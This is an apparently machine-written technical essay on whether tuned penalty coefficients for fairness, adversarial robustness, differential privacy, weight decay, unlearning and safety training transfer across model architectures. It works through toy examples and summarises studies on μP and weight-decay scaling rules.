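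Ding and colleagues predicted income from US census data and measured the demographic parity gap between men and women. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the gap fell from 19.1 percentage points in an ordinary logistic regression to 6.9 with the 2019 method, and to 2.2 or 3.1 with their two versions. The noise may have caused part of this fall, since it can blur the patterns that distinguish men from women. In one version the gap rose from 0.4 points at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ to 4.5 at $\varepsilon = 10$, where there is less noise, which would be consistent with this explanation. The gap results do not include a model with noise but no fairness penalty, which would have separated the effect of the noise from that of the penalty.

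None of this carries over to a neural network. A quadratic in a million parameters has about 500 billion coefficients, and each would need noise. A quadratic is also shaped like a single bowl or saddle, so it would describe a network's loss only close to one point.

### The same coefficient on a rescaled model

Even when the method still applies, the same coefficient can have a different effect. For example, a model might multiply its input by a single parameter $w$. With an input of 1 cm and a target of 1, the objective is $(w-1)^2 + cw^2$, and the best output at $c = 1$ is 0.5. If the developer measures the input in millimetres instead, the output becomes $10w$ and the objective becomes $(10w-1)^2 + cw^2$. The best output at $c = 1$ is then 0.99, because the second model can produce the same outputs as the first with a parameter a tenth as large, which makes the penalty a hundredth as large.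 Bringing the best output back to 0.5 requires $c = 100$.

Replacing the penalty with a limit on the parameter does not help, but applying either one to the output does:

| Rule | Output of first model | Output of second model |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the parameter, $c = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Squared parameter at most 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Penalty on the output, $c = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared output at most 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

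TRADES, the parity penalty and the membership-inference penalty all act on outputs, so a change of scale like this one leaves their best solutions unchanged. The change still affects training, however. With the output penalty, gradient descent works at any step size below 0.5 on the first model, but only below 0.005 on the second.

Real model families differ in more than scale. The case against reusing coefficients rests on four premises:

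- Gradients differ in size between architectures, so a fixed coefficient gives a penalty a different share of each step.
- Some models have more capacity than others, so the same reduction in a penalty costs them less accuracy.
- Normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals, can cancel changes in the size of the weights.
- Pretrained models start from different parameters, which may already satisfy one term or be far from satisfying it.

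Ramirez and colleagues similarly argue that a coefficient's effect depends on the scale and shape of the functions it weights, so a value that works for one architecture may fail on another. They argue that constraint levels should transfer more naturally because these are set in the units of the desired outcome. Their experiments do not reuse a coefficient or constraint level from one architecture on another, so both claims need other evidence.

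### Capacity and the price of a penalty

Differences in capacity matter even when the penalty acts on outputs. Suppose a model scores two applicants from different groups, and the correct scores are 1 and 0. The task loss is the sum of the squared errors, and the penalty is the squared difference between the scores. A flexible model can produce any pair of scores. A rigid one, with less informative features, always gives the second applicant half the first one's score.

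At a coefficient of 4, the best scores differ by 0.11 in the flexible model and 0.22 in the rigid one, which needs a coefficient of 13 to reach 0.11. A developer who checked only a coefficient of 1 would wrongly conclude that the coefficient carries over, because the difference there is 0.33 in both models. A limit of 0.11 on the difference, by contrast, means the same thing for both models. The rigid model still performs worse at that limit, with a task loss of 0.62 compared with 0.40 for the flexible model.

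A coefficient tuned for an output penalty on one model family works on another if both families can produce the same outputs on the data and training finds the best ones, but both conditions are doubtful in practice. A logistic regression cannot represent the decision boundaries that a deep network can, and training may take two deep networks to different solutions even if both could fit the training data.

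### Learning rates and scaling rules

The best evidence that settings can carry over concerns learning rates within one family. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports that the best learning rate for a small fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 shifted by roughly a factor of ten as its width, the number of units in each layer, rose from 256 to 8,192. The narrow network's best rate worked very badly on the widest one.

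This supports the premise about gradient scale, but the paper also gives a way to correct for it. Each unit sums contributions from the whole previous layer. If that layer becomes four times as wide and every weight changes by the same amount in a coordinated way, the unit's signal changes four times as much. The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, compensates by scaling the initial weights and learning rates of different layers with width. For the hidden layers of a transformer trained with the Adam optimiser, the learning rate falls in proportion to width. Under these rules, the best base learning rate hardly changed with width.

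*Tensor Programs V* describes tuning a model with 40 million parameters and using its settings on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% of the computation needed to train the large model once. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings, but the two runs also differed in numerical precision and in how they encoded word positions, so the settings may not explain the whole difference. On a translation task and on BERT, an earlier language model, copying settings without μP made training diverge, while copying them with μP matched or beat published results.

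*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) extends the result to three designs that combine attention layers with state-space layers, which process text through a running internal state. One base learning rate was best, or within 0.1% of the best, for all three designs at both widths tested. The learning rate therefore does not always need retuning when the architecture changes.

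Penalties are harder to transfer between models. *Tensor Programs V* lists dropout and weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, among the settings that do not carry over under μP. The right amount of either depends on dataset size as well as model size, and a rule based on width alone does not account for dataset size. Penalties for robustness or fairness are not mainly meant to prevent overfitting, so this reasoning may not apply to them in full. It does apply to the part of their effect that comes from overfitting, which was considerable in the adversarially trained networks that Yang and colleagues studied.

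### Normalisation layers and weight decay

In plain gradient descent, weight decay is the same as the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$. Transformers mostly use AdamW instead, which updates the weights $W$ by

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,(\hat{G} + \lambda W)$$

where $\hat{G}$ is the gradient divided by its recent size. Multiplying the task loss by ten would leave $\hat{G}$ unchanged, so this coefficient does not depend on the scale of the loss. Adam gives no such protection to a fairness or robustness penalty inside the loss, because it rescales the combined gradient and keeps the proportions between the terms.

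Normalisation layers create a different problem, because doubling all the weights in a layer does not change the network's output if the next layer normalises the result. A penalty on the size of those weights therefore does not limit what the network computes. If the training objective is an ordinary weighted sum of its terms, the weights could shrink almost to zero and remove nearly all of the penalty without changing any predictions, so the penalty's coefficient would not set a trade-off.

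Weight decay still matters in such networks because it changes how fast they learn. Halving the weights before a normalisation layer doubles their gradient. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, argue that this is why μP works less well late in training. After many AdamW steps, the size of the weights settles at a level proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, whatever it was at the start. They measured how strongly a layer can stretch its input and found that the maximum grows roughly as

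$$\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}\; d^{\,0.75}$$

where $d$ is now the width. Under μP the learning rate $\eta$ is proportional to $1/d$, so the stretching grows as $d^{0.25}/\sqrt{\lambda}$. It stays constant only if $\lambda$ grows with the square root of the width. With this rule, both the learning rate and the weight decay carried over between transformers of different widths. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern in a simple model trained on random data, which suggests that the rule comes from the architecture and not from the text.

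Other studies support different rules. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), as summarised in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026), finds that learning rates carry over when the product $\eta\lambda$ stays constant, so that weights shrink by the same fraction per step at every width. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) finds that, when larger models train on more text, this constant-product rule makes transfer less reliable as weight decay increases. It suggests keeping the total shrinkage over the run constant instead. If the width quadruples and training runs 16 times as long, the shrinkage per step stays the same under the constant-product rule, halves under the rule of Fan and colleagues, and falls to a sixteenth under the constant-total rule. The constant-total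 rule reduced the drift in the best learning rate, but sensitivity to other learning rates still changed with width.

Measurements of the best coefficient do not even agree on the direction in which it moves. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares transformers trained on 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter:

| Model | Parameters | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|
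| Llama-2 | 0.5 billion | 0.5 |
| Llama-2 | 1 billion | 0.5 |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.6 |
| Llama-2 | 4 billion | 1.0 |

All four values are well above the usual default of 0.1. Model size mattered more here than the choice between two transformer designs, and the gap between 0.5 and 0.6 may only reflect which values the researchers tried. The best value also fell when models were trained on more text per parameter.

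*Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) reports that larger models trained with Muon, a newer optimiser, tolerated less weight decay. Every constant value tested improved the models with 162 million and 405 million parameters, but only the two smallest values helped the model with 1.4 billion, and only slightly. A temporary schedule transferred much better. The researchers used the smallest model to choose a weight decay of 0.15 for the first 44% of training, then applied this schedule unchanged to the largest model, where it lowered the loss by 0.0275 compared with no weight decay and by 0.0264 compared with the best constant value. Whether a setting transfers can therefore depend on how the developer applies it, as well as on the model.

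Some experiments with short runs find that weight decay hardly matters. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* found no significant benefit from it in runs of 2,000 steps. In the study of hybrid designs, which also used 2,000 steps, adding weight decay changed the loss by at most 0.4% at the shared learning rate, but raised one model's loss by 11% at three times that rate. That study's runs were too short for weight decay to take full effect in the wider models, so they provide little evidence about long training.

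### Robust fine-tuning across architectures

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* comes closest to testing a defence across model families. It covers 40 pretrained image models with 5 to 90 million parameters, including convolutional networks, attention-based networks such as vision transformers, and hybrids of the two. The researchers fine-tuned each model on six small datasets with TRADES and with plain adversarial training. They retuned the learning rates and weight decay for every combination but kept the TRADES coefficient at 1, because plain adversarial training has no matching setting.

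After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, TRADES had an advantage in convolutional and hybrid networks, but the two methods did about equally well in attention-based ones. The advantage of TRADES also grew with model size. The same coefficient therefore helped some architectures more than others, as the premise about capacity would suggest.

This does not show that the best coefficient differs between model families. Attention-based networks might have gained from TRADES at a coefficient of 6, or 6 might have been best for every family. A value of 1 is low compared with the 5 or 6 that researchers commonly use on CIFAR-10. Each combination also had the same 140 minutes of computation for tuning, so large models got fewer tuning attempts, and some of the differences between architectures may come from how well the researchers could tune them. Repeating the experiment with four or five coefficients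 per architecture would test whether the best coefficient differs.

The study's evidence on pretraining is clearer. Models that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet took the top three places when the researchers fine-tuned for only five epochs or retrained only the last layer. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best of them ranked ninth. Moving from medium to large networks improved the average score by 12% with adversarial pretraining and by 43% with ordinary supervised pretraining. Pretraining therefore affects how much a model can gain from further robust training, and the effect varies with the length of that training.

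The researchers also suggest that adversarially pretrained models do better if fine-tuning uses a different loss from pretraining. The evidence for this is weak. All of these models had been pretrained with plain adversarial training, so "a different loss" always meant TRADES, which did better overall anyway. The different loss won on five of six datasets. If the two losses were equally good, that would happen by chance about 11% of the time, although the study gives a p-value of 0.041.

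### Moving DP-SGD to another architecture

DP-SGD's privacy guarantee carries over to other model families much better than its accuracy does. None of the settings that determine the privacy budget $\varepsilon$ involves the architecture, so the same values give the same guarantee for a logistic regression and a transformer, provided that each record has its own gradient.

DP-SGD requires each example's gradient to depend on that example alone. Batch normalisation breaks this condition because it rescales each example using statistics from the whole batch. A developer who applies DP-SGD to a convolutional network with batch normalisation therefore has to change the network, and no clipping limit or noise level tuned elsewhere can fix the problem. Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, rescales each example separately, so it does not cause this problem.

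The same clipping limit $C$ does not have the same effect on every model. In the rescaling example without a penalty, suppose both models' outputs are 0.2 away from their target. Their gradients have lengths 0.4 and 4, so a limit of 1 leaves the first unchanged and shortens the second by three quarters. The same noise in the parameter also moves the second model's output ten times as far. Both models would have the same guarantee after the same number of steps, but one could be much less accurate.

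Model size adds to the problem. At the same noise level and clipping limit, a network with a thousand times as many parameters receives a noise vector about 32 times as long. This increase alone does not determine how much accuracy is lost, because much of the noise may fall in directions that barely affect the output, and a pretrained model may need fewer steps. But a developer who moves to a much larger model should expect to retune the clipping limit, learning rate and batch size, even if $\varepsilon$ stays the same.

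### Unlearning and safety terms in language models

The same issue arises in language models when developers use a penalty to remove knowledge or prevent harmful answers. In unlearning, developers try to make a trained model lose specific information, such as the text of a private document. A simple objective is the loss on ordinary text minus $c$ times the loss on the text to forget.

The effect of $c$ depends on the probability the model already assigns to that text. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If one model gives the token a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.5, the gradients are 0.01 and 0.5. With plain gradient descent, the same coefficient initially pushes the second model's score 50 times as hard. As unlearning lowers $p$ in the first model, its gradient grows, so the right coefficient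 also depends on how long the unlearning lasts.

A limit on the loss for the forgotten text would be easier to carry over to another model family, but only if the developer measures the loss in comparable units. Language models split text into tokens differently. If two models give a document the same probability but one uses half as many tokens, its average loss per token is twice as high. A limit on the probability of the whole document would avoid this difference.

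Safety training has a similar problem of scale. If a developer trains a new reward model whose scores are twice as large, the coefficient on harmfulness must also double to keep the same balance. A limit on the average harmfulness score does not depend on the scale of the reward, but it means the same thing only if the new harmfulness model gives the same responses the same scores. Safe RLHF started from a single language model, Alpaca-7B, so its results do not show whether its multiplier or its limit would work on another.

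### Several defences at once

Changing the model family can alter the balance between defences. In the earlier one-parameter model, the task loss is $(w-2)^2$, the two penalties are $w^2$ and $(w-3)^2$, and the best output is 1.67 when all coefficients are 1. Suppose the first penalty acts on the parameter and the other two terms act on the output. If a different model family outputs $10w$ instead of $w$, the best output rises to 2.49, almost the same as if the first penalty were absent. The second defence gets stronger, and the task loss roughly doubles, from 0.11 to 0.24. A developer who measured only the second defence would think the settings had carried over well.

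Raising every coefficient by the same factor would not restore the old balance, because only the parameter penalty has lost its effect. One adjustment would be enough if a new architecture changed all the penalties by the same factor. Experiments are needed to determine which of these happens with robustness, fairness and privacy terms in real networks.

The weight-decay studies do not show whether tuned defence settings work on other model families, because they vary a general-purpose penalty and measure only the training or validation loss. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tests one defence at a fixed coefficient. The experiments on pairs of defences, including those behind Def\Con, retune settings for a given task but do not test the tuned values on another architecture. Some methods in the survey by Duddu and colleagues use variants of standard architectures or algorithms made for one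 combination of defences, and their coefficients may have no direct equivalent in another model.

A direct test would tune all the coefficients on one family, reuse them on a second, and compare the result with the best settings found by a fresh search on the second. With three penalties, each family would need its own 125-run grid of the kind described earlier. The test would also need strong attacks adapted to each family, because a weak attack could make a defence appear to work on the second family when it doesn't. Constraint levels would need to be reused in the same way, to find out whether they save the developer from retuning or only replace it with tuning the multiplier's step size.
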